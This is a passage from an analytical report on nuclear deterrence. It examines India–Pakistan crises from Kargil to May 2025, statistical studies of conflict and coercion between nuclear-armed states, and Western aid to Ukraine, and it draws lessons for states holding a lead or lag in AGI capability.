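Disputes were between five and six times as frequent once both countries had nuclear weapons within reach. The largest increase came around 1990, when the revolt in Indian Kashmir was also spreading. Indian misrule, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected politicians, had provoked the revolt, and Kapur accepts that Pakistan exploited the revolt but did not create it. Some of the increase would probably have happened without nuclear weapons. The rise after the 1998 tests was much smaller.

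The starting date also favours Kapur's conclusion, because the count begins just after the 1971 war, when Pakistan had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, and was in no condition to start another war. The figures don't measure how severe the fighting was, since any month with a military confrontation counts as a dispute month.

### Did nuclear weapons keep the crises small?

Ganguly and the political scientist Devin Hagerty give most weight to how severe the crises became, and argue that nuclear deterrence is the main reason neither became a major war. The best evidence for their view is a comparison with 1965. When Pakistan tried to seize Kashmir that year, India responded by attacking across the international border. In 1999 India faced regular Pakistani troops on its own side of the Line of Control and did not cross it, even though fighting elsewhere would have been easier than attacking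 up a mountain.

Kapur partly attributes Indian leaders' restraint at Kargil to their fear of nuclear escalation, and his explanation of Pakistan's behaviour depends on that fear. Ganguly attributes the effects of the paradox to a "fear of nuclear escalation", which is close to Kapur's mechanism. They therefore disagree partly about whether "stability–instability paradox" is the right name for this mechanism. The more important disagreement is whether nuclear weapons made South Asia safer. Kapur thinks they encouraged the crises, while Ganguly and Hagerty emphasise that they stopped those crises from becoming large wars.

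Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, gives an Indian view that deterrence has helped to prevent full-scale war since 1998, but that Pakistan also used its nuclear weapons as "strategic immunity" at Kargil while it tried to change the border. On this view, nuclear weapons made small conflicts more likely and large ones less likely. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how reliably the small conflicts can be kept from escalating.

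The two crises cannot show that nuclear danger alone would have restrained India, because it was one of several reasons for restraint. In 1999 India stayed on its side of the Line of Control partly because it began to win there. Had its troops failed to retake Tololing, India would have had to accept the loss of territory or widen the war, and Malik's remark suggests that widening it was a real possibility. In 2002 India had lost the advantage of surprise, its army was not ready for a short war, and an attack would have angered the United States.

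### A weaker state with less to fear

Kapur's argument matters for AGI because it shows that secure nuclear weapons also give the weaker state room to act. A laggard losing markets and allies would have as much reason as Pakistan to be dissatisfied with the way things were going. It could sabotage the leader's data centres, arm the leader's enemies or seize a disputed island, and rely on the risk of nuclear war to limit the leader's response. The leader's superior forces would then help only if it could use them without seeming to threaten the laggard's survival.

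The two sides would therefore also disagree about how much nuclear danger is desirable. A leader with much better conventional forces would want its rival to believe that fighting could stay limited. A laggard would want the leader to fear that it would escalate, and might keep its nuclear threshold vague or refuse arms control agreements that made escalation less likely. The leader could mistake this for recklessness when it was the laggard's best protection against a stronger army.

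Pakistan could hold its ground early in a war, which an AGI laggard might not be able to do. For the first few weeks, its forces near the border were about as strong as India's, and its soldiers at Kargil were hard to dislodge. If an AGI leader could detect an incursion at once and reverse it within hours, the laggard would have little time to present it as a fait accompli or wait for foreign mediators.

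Even with these advantages, Pakistan gained no territory at Kargil. The danger of nuclear war protected Pakistan from invasion, but India could still retake the posts Pakistani soldiers had seized, because doing so did not threaten Pakistan's survival. In 2002 India had no similarly limited way to punish Pakistan for supporting militants. Its army then planned for faster and smaller attacks, and from 2016 India began to strike across the Line of Control.

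## India's strikes on Pakistan from 2016 to 2025

India used force against Pakistan three times between 2016 and 2025. Each time it was responding to an attack in Kashmir that it blamed on militants based in Pakistan, and each response went further than the last. In 2016 its soldiers raided across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory. In May 2025 it fired missiles into Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army, and three days later it hit air bases and radars across the country. It never sent an army over the border, although its planners had originally intended to.

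### Cold Start and full-spectrum deterrence

Two years after the slow mobilisation of 2002, the Indian army drew up a faster plan called Cold Start. Smaller armoured groups based near the border would cross it within days of a terrorist attack. South Asian Voices (2025) describes the aim as capturing territory quickly to extract concessions. The army would have to take land valuable enough to bargain with, without advancing so far that it crossed Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

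Nobody in India could be sure how shallow an incursion had to be to avoid a nuclear response, because General Kidwai had not said how much lost territory might trigger one. Lahore, Pakistan's second city, is only about 25 kilometres from the border.

Pakistan responded with full-spectrum deterrence, which the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, describes as a posture meant to offset India's conventional advantage at every level of conflict. The best-known weapon in this posture is the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, first tested in 2011. A threat to fire it at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Delhi over the loss of a few border villages.

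India's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but to retaliate massively if anyone uses them against it. India has reason to doubt that Pakistan would start a nuclear war over a shallow incursion, and Pakistan has reason to doubt that India would destroy Pakistani cities over the loss of a few tanks and lose its own in return. Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan of West Point's Modern War Institute add that the victim of a small nuclear strike could not tell whether it was a warning or the start of an all-out attack.

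Asma Shakir Khawaja defends the Pakistani posture in *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium* (The Friday Times, 2026). She argues that the weapons are meant to make their use unnecessary, and that they succeed if they leave India no room for a full-scale conventional war. India has never tried Cold Start. Fear of the Nasr may be one reason, but India's army was also short of equipment for such an offensive, and later Indian governments found ways to punish Pakistan without holding territory.

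### Uri and Balakot

In September 2016, militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. Eleven days later, India announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control and attacked militants waiting to infiltrate. Pakistan denied the raid and said two of its soldiers had died in ordinary cross-border firing. The denial suited both governments, because India could still claim to have punished Pakistan, and Pakistan did not have to retaliate.

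The next crisis, in February 2019, was harder to hide. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, and Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot. India claimed to have killed many militants, while Pakistan said the bombs landed on an empty hillside. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it soon returned. Indian air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake. Both governments could claim success to their voters, and neither escalated further.

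### 7 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers had singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan. Akhtar writes that India shared no evidence, and that Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation. The political scientist Christopher Clary, whose *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) is the fullest early account of what followed, agrees that India released little evidence. But he notes that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

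India began with an economic measure, suspending the Indus Waters Treaty on 23 April. The treaty shares out the rivers that Pakistan's farms depend on. Pakistan replied the next day that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. The army attacked the seven nearest with guided artillery and drones. The air force used cruise missiles and glide bombs against Muridke and Bahawalpur, towns long linked to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India had not hit Punjab so deeply since the war of 1971. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths, and India said it had killed over 100 terrorists. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had expected an attack for two weeks and had been emptying likely targets.

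A large air battle followed. Akhtar says more than 40 Pakistani fighters faced more than 80 Indian aircraft, and calls it the first jet-era dogfight between nuclear-armed states. But Soviet and American pilots had fought over Korea, and Indian and Pakistani pilots had clashed in 2019. Both sides fired long-range missiles, apparently without leaving their own airspace.

Pakistan says it shot down six Indian aircraft. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified two of the wrecks as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, which Pakistan does not fly. Clary finds evidence for up to four losses. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also counts four, adding a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30, while Akhtar counts five. India at first refused to comment. On 31 May its chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, admitted losing aircraft but gave no number and rejected the figure of six.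 In August the head of the Indian air force said that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

India's restraint may have contributed to its losses. It had avoided all Pakistani military targets that night, including air defences, to show that it did not want a wider war. Its pilots therefore faced defences that India had chosen to leave intact.

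### 8 to 10 May

India said Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India on the night of 7 May, which Pakistan's military denied. India replied in the morning with Israeli-made drones that home in on radar signals, and said it had knocked out an air defence radar at Lahore. It described this as a response in the same domain and with the same intensity. But most Pakistanis had heard from their army that Pakistan had not attacked, so they saw the drones over Lahore and Karachi as new aggression.

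The exchange the following night was similar but somewhat larger. India reported Pakistani drones at 36 locations and attacked four air defence sites in Pakistan. Many of the Pakistani drones were cheap, perhaps meant to clutter Indian radars and find weak points, and they did little damage.

The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. Shortly after midnight, Indian defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile about 130 kilometres from the border. At about 2.30 a.m. Pakistani time, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base outside Rawalpindi, and the explosions woke people in Islamabad. India said it struck eleven military sites that night, including air bases, radars and command centres. Satellite images show hits on most of the air bases and craters in runways. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, judged that the damage would not disable the bases.

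Pakistan said it had attacked 15 Indian air bases with drones and missiles and caused major damage. India admitted limited damage at four sites, and no public image clearly shows more than that. The two countries dispute the order of events. India says it hit Pakistani air bases after relentless Pakistani drone attacks. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that India's strike on the Nur Khan air base "left us with no option but to retaliate" (report carried by BusinessWorld).

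Fewer than 200 people died in the four days of fighting in May 2025, compared with more than 1,000 soldiers at Kargil. Shelling along the Line of Control killed more than 50 of those who died in 2025, and possibly most of them. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls this the most severe confrontation since 1971, which is true of the reach of the strikes but not of the death toll.

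### Who stopped the fighting

On 8 May the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence, Vance called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. The call came before the strikes on the air bases. Officials have not said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary suggests that it may have concerned preparations to launch conventional ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

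Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Between these statements, or slightly before them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and offered American help to start talks with India. Clary thinks Rubio probably obtained Pakistan's agreement to a ceasefire in that call or soon afterwards. The Pakistani and Indian directors of military operations then agreed on the ceasefire by telephone at 3.30 p.m. Indian time. President Trump announced it two hours later, before either country did.

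India maintains that the two armies arranged the ceasefire themselves, while Pakistan credits the Americans. Both accounts are partly right. The two officers made the formal agreement, but Rubio had been carrying messages beforehand. India insisted on the military channel partly because it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir. Rubio also announced that the two countries would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, which India promptly denied. Trump later claimed to have used trade as an inducement, and India denied that too.

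### What precision weapons and drones changed

In 2025 India could destroy specific buildings deep inside Pakistan without sending a soldier or a pilot across the border. New technology had given it a limited conventional option that Bowen thinks it lacked in 2002. This is good evidence that better weapons can give a state more military options below the nuclear threshold, which an AGI leader would hope to gain on a much larger scale.

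Precision weapons also made it less dangerous to strike deep inside Pakistan. Striking far inside a nuclear-armed state would once have meant sending bombers or an invading army. The missiles of 7 May reached further than the raids of 2016, but they took no territory and left Pakistan's army intact, so they were far from meeting the first two of Kidwai's conditions for using nuclear weapons.

Drones were useful to both governments because they were more forceful than a protest and less provocative than an air raid, but they also created misunderstandings. Pakistan could deny sending its first wave, which made India's counterattack look unprovoked. By the last night there had been so many exchanges that, in Clary's judgement, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. India presented its attacks on radars as measured replies, but each successful one left Pakistan more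 exposed to the next air strike, and a Pakistani commander could reasonably have taken them as preparation for it.

India's advantage was narrower than its larger economy and armed forces would suggest, because Pakistan had bought modern Chinese equipment. An American official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters had shot down Indian aircraft, while a retired Indian general thought Chinese surface-to-air missiles were more likely responsible. An AGI laggard may similarly be able to get technology from a stronger partner, though that would help less if the leader were far ahead of everyone. Pakistan also adapted quickly. Its conventional rockets and missiles had done India little harm in May 2025, and in August it announced a new command for them.

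### What India gained

India showed that it could hit militant groups and air bases anywhere in Pakistan. Clary sees the strikes of 7 May mainly as a coercive signal, since they were unlikely to weaken the groups much. Modi said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war. Many Indians think the most important result is that India hit Pakistan hard without starting a nuclear war, because Pakistan had long relied on the fear of one to limit India's response.

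By Pakistan's account, it shot down several modern aircraft belonging to a larger air force, struck back, and brought Washington into the dispute over Kashmir. Its government promoted Munir to field marshal ten days after the ceasefire. The army had an excellent reputation at home after the conflict, even though India's campaign was meant to punish it for supporting militants.

Neither account shows that Pakistan changed its conduct. The ceasefire did not require it to hand over anyone or close a camp. India may have aimed more at deterrence than compellence. If so, the only evidence of success would be an absence of later attacks, and that would be weak evidence. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (September 2026) praises the operation's brevity and limited message but judges that Pakistan is apparently willing to risk another such operation. Clary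 expects the losses to induce some caution in the near term but later crises to be worse.

India's experience suggests that an AGI leader could punish a laggard much more easily than it could make the laggard obey. India could have repeated the strikes of 10 May, at least for a while, but it stopped without a political concession because it judged that further gains were not worth a longer and more dangerous crisis.

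### Whether the nuclear threshold moved

Margulies and Sullivan argue that open fighting between nuclear-armed states need not lead towards a nuclear exchange, though they accept that some risk remains. They reason that when such a state chooses to fight over something less than its survival, it has already decided that the issue is not worth a nuclear war. They also write that neither country felt the need to signal a willingness to use nuclear weapons, but the announced meeting of the National Command Authority suggests otherwise. Another weakness in their argument is that the country attacked may escalate even if the attacker chooses to keep the war limited. Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. India meant to send a message by striking so close to the capital, but Pakistan had to judge within minutes whether an attack on its nuclear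 command was beginning.

Trump claimed in the 2026 State of the Union address that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war". *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) does not go that far but says the claim has some merit. According to Clary, there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, and no good evidence supports the rumour that India hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. Both governments kept to their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

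The evidence fits the view that Pakistan's nuclear threshold did not move and India learned how much it could do without crossing that threshold. India took no land and did not destroy a large part of Pakistan's forces. Suspending the water treaty came closer to Kidwai's condition about economic strangulation, but India had not cut off the rivers. Pakistan might therefore have tolerated similar strikes in 2002 if India had been able to carry them out. Nobody can check this, and a government's threshold may also depend on who is in power and how frightened they are.

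India and Pakistan had an estimated eight warheads each in 1999. By 2025, India had about 180 and Pakistan about 170. India became bolder while both arsenals grew, as Snyder would have predicted. But the arsenals alone cannot explain the change, because India also acquired cruise missiles and armed drones in those years, and from 2014 it had a prime minister who had promised to be tougher on Pakistan.

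Pakistan can reasonably say that full-spectrum deterrence worked, since India sent no ground forces and stopped after four days, while India can reasonably say that Pakistan's nuclear threats no longer protect militants. These claims are compatible, and together they leave both governments confident. BASIC's fuller report, *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), draws on its earlier research, which found that past crises ended because each side trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or go nuclear. That trust could fail if India starts the next crisis by striking air bases, as it did at the end of this one, or if Pakistan fires its missiles on the first night.

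### Indian and Pakistani doctrine in late 2026

An editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, *No to strategic imbalance* (22 October 2026), accused India of unilaterally rewriting its strategic doctrine. It reported that two advisers to Pakistan's National Command Authority suspected India of moving towards a posture that would allow it to use nuclear weapons first.

The new doctrine India adopted that week was for its army. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, released it on 23 October, according to Daily Pioneer's *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference* (2026). Rana's *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine* (2026) quotes the defence ministry's description of it as a framework for "the evolving character of warfare and future conflicts". The report mentions drones, precision strikes, cyber operations and artificial intelligence, but does not mention any change in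 nuclear policy. India's official policy is still not to use nuclear weapons first. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, reaffirmed this in Geneva in February, according to New Kerala's *India Urges Global Action on Arms Control Amid Treaty Expirations* (2026).

The editorial's other evidence is an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026), SIPRI estimates that India has 190 warheads and Pakistan has 170, and that India may have deployed about 12 of its warheads on a submarine. SIPRI inferred the deployment partly from India's submarine patrols. IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* notes that the Indian government has not acknowledged the deployment or any formal change of nuclear doctrine.

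Warheads on a submarine are also weak evidence of a plan to strike first. A country that intends only to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack, and it usually gets them by keeping a submarine at sea with missiles ready to fire. But Pakistan has other grounds for suspicion. In 2019 Singh said that India's future policy on first use "depends on the circumstances", and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, noted at the time that the remark was not off the cuff. The Pakistani advisers said that their country would reconsider its own deployments to restore the balance. Pakistan may therefore move its nuclear weapons in response to a deployment that India has never confirmed.

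## Statistical studies of conflict between nuclear-armed states

Kapur's counts show that India and Pakistan had more military disputes once both had nuclear weapons within reach, but the disputes might have happened without the weapons. Participants' accounts don't settle the question because they can be read in different ways. General Malik told Kapur that India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999 mainly out of concern for world opinion. Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an upcoming election, and infers that the main reason was Pakistan's arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, quote both and see no way to choose between them on the available evidence.

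Statistical studies compare many pairs of states to test whether pairs in which both have nuclear weapons fight more or less than the rest. Their main difficulty is that there are very few such nuclear pairs.

### Wars and lesser disputes

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared every pair of states in the world. Disputes and wars were both more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in low-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus concluded that the stability–instability paradox was real.

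Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined this question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to do so. Bell and Miller also found that these pairs were not significantly more or less aggressive at lower levels of conflict.

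There isn't enough data to measure a difference of that size. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, which together provide 1,115 pair-years (one pair observed for one year). A ratio in the millions usually means that one group contained no wars. A standard statistical model then has no finite estimate, and the software outputs whatever huge number it had reached when the calculation stopped.

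Whether the group contains a war depends on Kargil, which only just meets the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. If Kargil is the only war in 1,115 pair-years, the true rate could plausibly range from one war in 44,000 pair-years to one in 200. If it doesn't count, the best estimate is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 300. These ranges are too narrow because they treat each year as independent, although one year of the Cold War was a lot like the next.

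Bell and Miller also accounted for how much each pair of states had fought in the past. This matters because states that expect to fight have more reason to build nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had fought three wars before Pakistan had a bomb, so comparing them with the average pair makes nuclear weapons look like the cause of hostility that predates them. Bailo and Goldsmith criticize analyses of every pair for giving Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan.

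A "not significant" result means only that the data can't distinguish the effect from chance. With so few nuclear pairs, a sizeable effect could easily go undetected, so Bell and Miller's results weaken Rauchhaus's case without establishing the opposite.

Later work also casts doubt on their one positive finding, that pairs with a single nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after getting the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that this result depends heavily on pooling every pair of states in one analysis. The evidence that nuclear weapons deter attack was more robust.

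### A handful of rivalries

Bailo and Goldsmith scored each pair for each year on an index that combines hostility and deaths, with 0 for a year without a dispute:

| Pair | Pair-years | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States, China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States, Soviet Union or Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States, Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union or Russia, China | 47 | 0.80 |
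| All 44 nuclear pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Pairs with none | 513,622 | 0.01 |

The five pairs with the most conflict account for roughly 85 per cent of all conflict between nuclear-armed states, which makes nuclear pairs as a group seem far more prone to conflict than others. The other 39 pairs average about 0.04, the same as pairs with one nuclear state, and 25 of them, such as Britain–France, had no conflict. Whether nuclear weapons appear to cause conflict therefore depends mostly on what a researcher compares these five rivalries with.

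Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial comparison case for each rivalry. For India and Pakistan, they took other pairs of rival states that did not both have nuclear weapons and weighted them so that their combined record matched India and Pakistan's up to 1990, when Pakistan became able to assemble a bomb. Egypt and Israel made up 57 per cent of the comparison case, and Greece and Turkey 32 per cent. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply, while conflict in the comparison case hardly changed.

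They found no such jump in the other two rivalries with enough data. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the twin's level after India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988. Conflict between the United States and North Korea was lower than the twin's after 2006.

Bailo and Goldsmith's study is one of the few tests of the stability–instability paradox that take conventional superiority into account. On a standard index of national power, India had on average 47 per cent of China's strength, Pakistan less than 20 per cent of India's, and North Korea less than 5 per cent of America's. Bailo and Goldsmith used Powell's model of brinkmanship to predict that conflict would rise where the weaker state cared more about the dispute. Pakistan and North Korea both met that condition, but conflict rose as predicted only between India and Pakistan.

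The Korean result is weak because the data end in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first nuclear test. That year, a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. The data barely reflect the sinking because none of the dead was American. The result for India and Pakistan has the same problem as Kapur's counts, because no combination of Egypt, Israel, Greece and Turkey could reproduce the revolt in Kashmir.

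For the Cold War rivalries, Bailo and Goldsmith had too little data from before the bomb to build twins, so they plotted the conflict over time. American conflict with the Soviet Union and with China rose after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and didn't clearly jump again when the other side got them. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose after China's first test in 1964, then subsided after two decades.

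All these studies measure the effect of acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas Snyder's claim was about how stable the balance is once states have them. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) tests that claim more directly by comparing nuclear-armed pairs according to how much either side stood to gain from striking first. Pairs with a more stable nuclear balance had more conventional conflict, as Snyder expected. The comparison excludes pairs without nuclear weapons, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, but it still has to rely on the same few rivalries.

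Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. When they measured indirect conflict, they found it significantly more likely between nuclear-armed states. Some of this difference may have little to do with nuclear weapons, because the states that have them also tend to have the money and reach to back a foreign war. But the finding fits the Cold War record, in which the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan while their own armies avoided fighting each other.

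### Who wins when states make demands

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, or in 20 per cent of their attempts, compared with 32 per cent for other states. Nuclear-armed states had no statistical advantage even when the target had no nuclear weapons.

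Ten successes at a 20 per cent success rate imply about 50 attempts, which is too few to show that nuclear weapons are a handicap, since chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. The figures do fit Sechser and Fuhrmann's more modest claim that nuclear weapons add little to coercion. A nuclear weapon can't take over a province, and using one would harm the challenger far more than winning most demands would benefit it.

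Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion from a different set of cases, crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, even if its rival has a secure second strike. A later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

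That estimate uses 52 observations from 20 crises. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that Kroenig enters every result twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat. They compare this to an exit poll that lists each voter twice and claims double the sample. Across the 20 crises, the superior and inferior sides won at similar rates.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 shows how much statistical results depend on how crises are coded. Kroenig codes it as a Soviet victory, which should count against the theory that nuclear superiority helps states win crises, since the United States had the larger arsenal. But he splits the crisis into pairs of states, and because the Soviet arsenal was larger than Britain's or France's, the same crisis also supplies four observations in the theory's favour. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the American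 commitment to defend its allies, the effect of superiority disappeared. Bowen, in a list of thirteen coercive demands, codes Berlin in 1961 as a Soviet failure. Both codings are defensible, because the Berlin Wall went up but the Western garrison stayed.

Other cases hardly involve coercion. In 1964 the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Moscow protested, and Kroenig's data record an American victory, although Washington had made no demands and won no concessions from Moscow.

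In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that an arsenal able to survive an attack mattered more than a larger one. This agrees with Bowen's emphasis on a strong second strike, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions from so small a sample. If they are right, a survivable arsenal would give an AGI leader little advantage over a laggard that also has one.

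In the post that opened the exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig (2013) pointed out that in some of their statistical models, conventionally weaker states were better at coercion than stronger ones, and argued that any data set with that result must be faulty. Kroenig counted seven such models, while a reader who checked the same appendix found a significant effect in only one of 69. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that conventional strength didn't predict the winner in Kroenig's study either. In both studies, what states did during the crisis, such as making a show of force, was a better predictor.

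### Why conventional strength seems not to matter

The idea of subnuclear dominance depends heavily on conventional superiority giving a state bargaining power. But crisis data would probably show similar success rates for strong and weak states even if superiority helped a great deal. For example, a strong state could demand a province and get it half the time, while a weak state demands fishing rights and also gets them half the time. Their success rates are the same, though the strong state gains far more. A strong state may also get much of what it wants without threatening anyone, and crisis data would omit those successes.

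Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition of success also excludes gains made by force. A state whose demand is refused has failed at compellence, even if it then takes what it wanted. By that standard, Athens failed against the island of Melos in 416 BC, when the Melians refused to submit and the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. An AGI leader that seized a disputed island after the laggard rejected its ultimatum would also count as a failure.

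Even identifying the challenger in a crisis can require judgment. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley questions such labels using the Cuban missile crisis. The United States made the demand, but it was responding to the Soviet missiles. If the Soviet Union is treated as the challenger, the crisis counts as a successful American defence rather than a successful American threat.

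Selection may also explain why overall success rates are modest. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find that nuclear compellence works about 30 per cent of the time. They expect a mixed record when outmatched governments can stay out of a crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* suggests that the results also conflict because crises follow different logics. If superiority helps in some crises but not others, its average effect will depend on which cases a study includes.

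### An AGI lead and the limits of the data

Suppose a large AGI lead doubled a state's chance of winning a crisis from 20 to 40 per cent. Researchers would need about 160 crises, half with such a lead and half without, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Kroenig found 20 crises between nuclear-armed states in the period he studied, which is too few for any improvement in method to make up for.

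The data include very unequal pairs. The United States is more than 20 times as strong as North Korea on the index that Bailo and Goldsmith used. But that index combines population, steel production, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending, so it would not reflect most of an AGI lead, at least until the lead had produced more steel or larger armies. A state could develop far better drones and cyberweapons than its rival without scoring any higher.

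So the studies can't rule out that a big enough technological lead would make coercion much easier. But the burden of proof is on those who expect this, because conventional advantages large enough to decide most wars have not produced a visible advantage in coercion. The finding on indirect conflict is more encouraging for an AGI leader, which could give a partner weapons, targeting and intelligence that the lagging state could not match, without sending its own troops to fight.

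## Ukraine: Western support under Russian nuclear threats

Since Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its European allies have helped arm the Ukrainians but have not fought beside them. The war is the largest recent example of the indirect conflict that Atwell and Logan found to be more common between nuclear-armed states. It is also closer to an AGI leader's situation than Berlin, Cuba or the Sino-Soviet border, because neither Russia nor the United States could hope to disarm the other. Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, and the United States has nearly as many.

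In most other respects the coalition was far ahead. SIPRI estimates that NATO members spent about ten times as much on their armed forces in 2024 as Russia did. Russia pays its soldiers and factories less, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The war therefore tests how much of a large conventional advantage a coalition can use when it cannot prevent its opponent from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

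### Shelter for the invasion and for the supply lines

In December 2021, more than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden ruled out sending American troops to defend it. Putin could therefore attack without much fear that a stronger army would intervene. In March 2022, Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, a study for Marine Corps University Press, Park (2026) calls this an extended stability–instability paradox. Snyder's original paradox involved two nuclear-armed rivals fighting each other. In the extended version, a nuclear stalemate between a great power and the patrons of its non-nuclear victim leaves room for a long conventional war on the victim's territory. Park also describes an "inverse" effect, in which Russia's arsenal both emboldens Russia and deters NATO from sending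 troops or enforcing a no-fly zone.

Park uses the extended paradox to dispute John Mearsheimer's view that Russia invaded in self-defence against NATO's expansion. Park reasons that if nuclear weapons make Russia safe, NATO forces in Ukraine could not threaten its existence, so Moscow must have wanted status and regional dominance. But Lieber and Press point out that a government with a secure arsenal can still feel insecure. Park's reasoning alone therefore can't establish why Putin invaded.

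The West also might not have fought for Ukraine even if Russia had had no nuclear weapons. President Obama said in 2016 that Ukraine would be vulnerable to Russian military domination whatever the United States did, because Ukraine mattered more to Moscow than to Washington. Russia's conventional forces also looked much more formidable before the invasion than after it. However, an American-led coalition did fight Iraq over Kuwait in 1991.

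NATO's nuclear weapons and its promise of collective defence protected Western arms shipments while they were on NATO territory. Most of the arms reached Ukraine through Poland, where depots and airfields were within easy range of Russian missiles. In March 2022 a Russian deputy foreign minister called the arms convoys legitimate targets, and the next day Russian missiles hit a training base at Yavoriv, in Ukraine, about 25 kilometres from the Polish border. Russia did not bomb the Polish depots, but Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence for sabotage in Europe, including incendiary parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024.

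The same protection could help or hurt an AGI leader. A laggard could invade a neighbour and rely on its nuclear arsenal to keep the leader's forces out. But the leader could supply the neighbour with weapons from a protected country next door, which the laggard could not attack.

### What the West refused, delayed and allowed

Ukraine asked for most of the important weapons months or years before it got them. Russia usually warned of serious consequences if the weapons were supplied, but Western governments usually agreed to send them in the end.

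| Measure | Western decision | Russian warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
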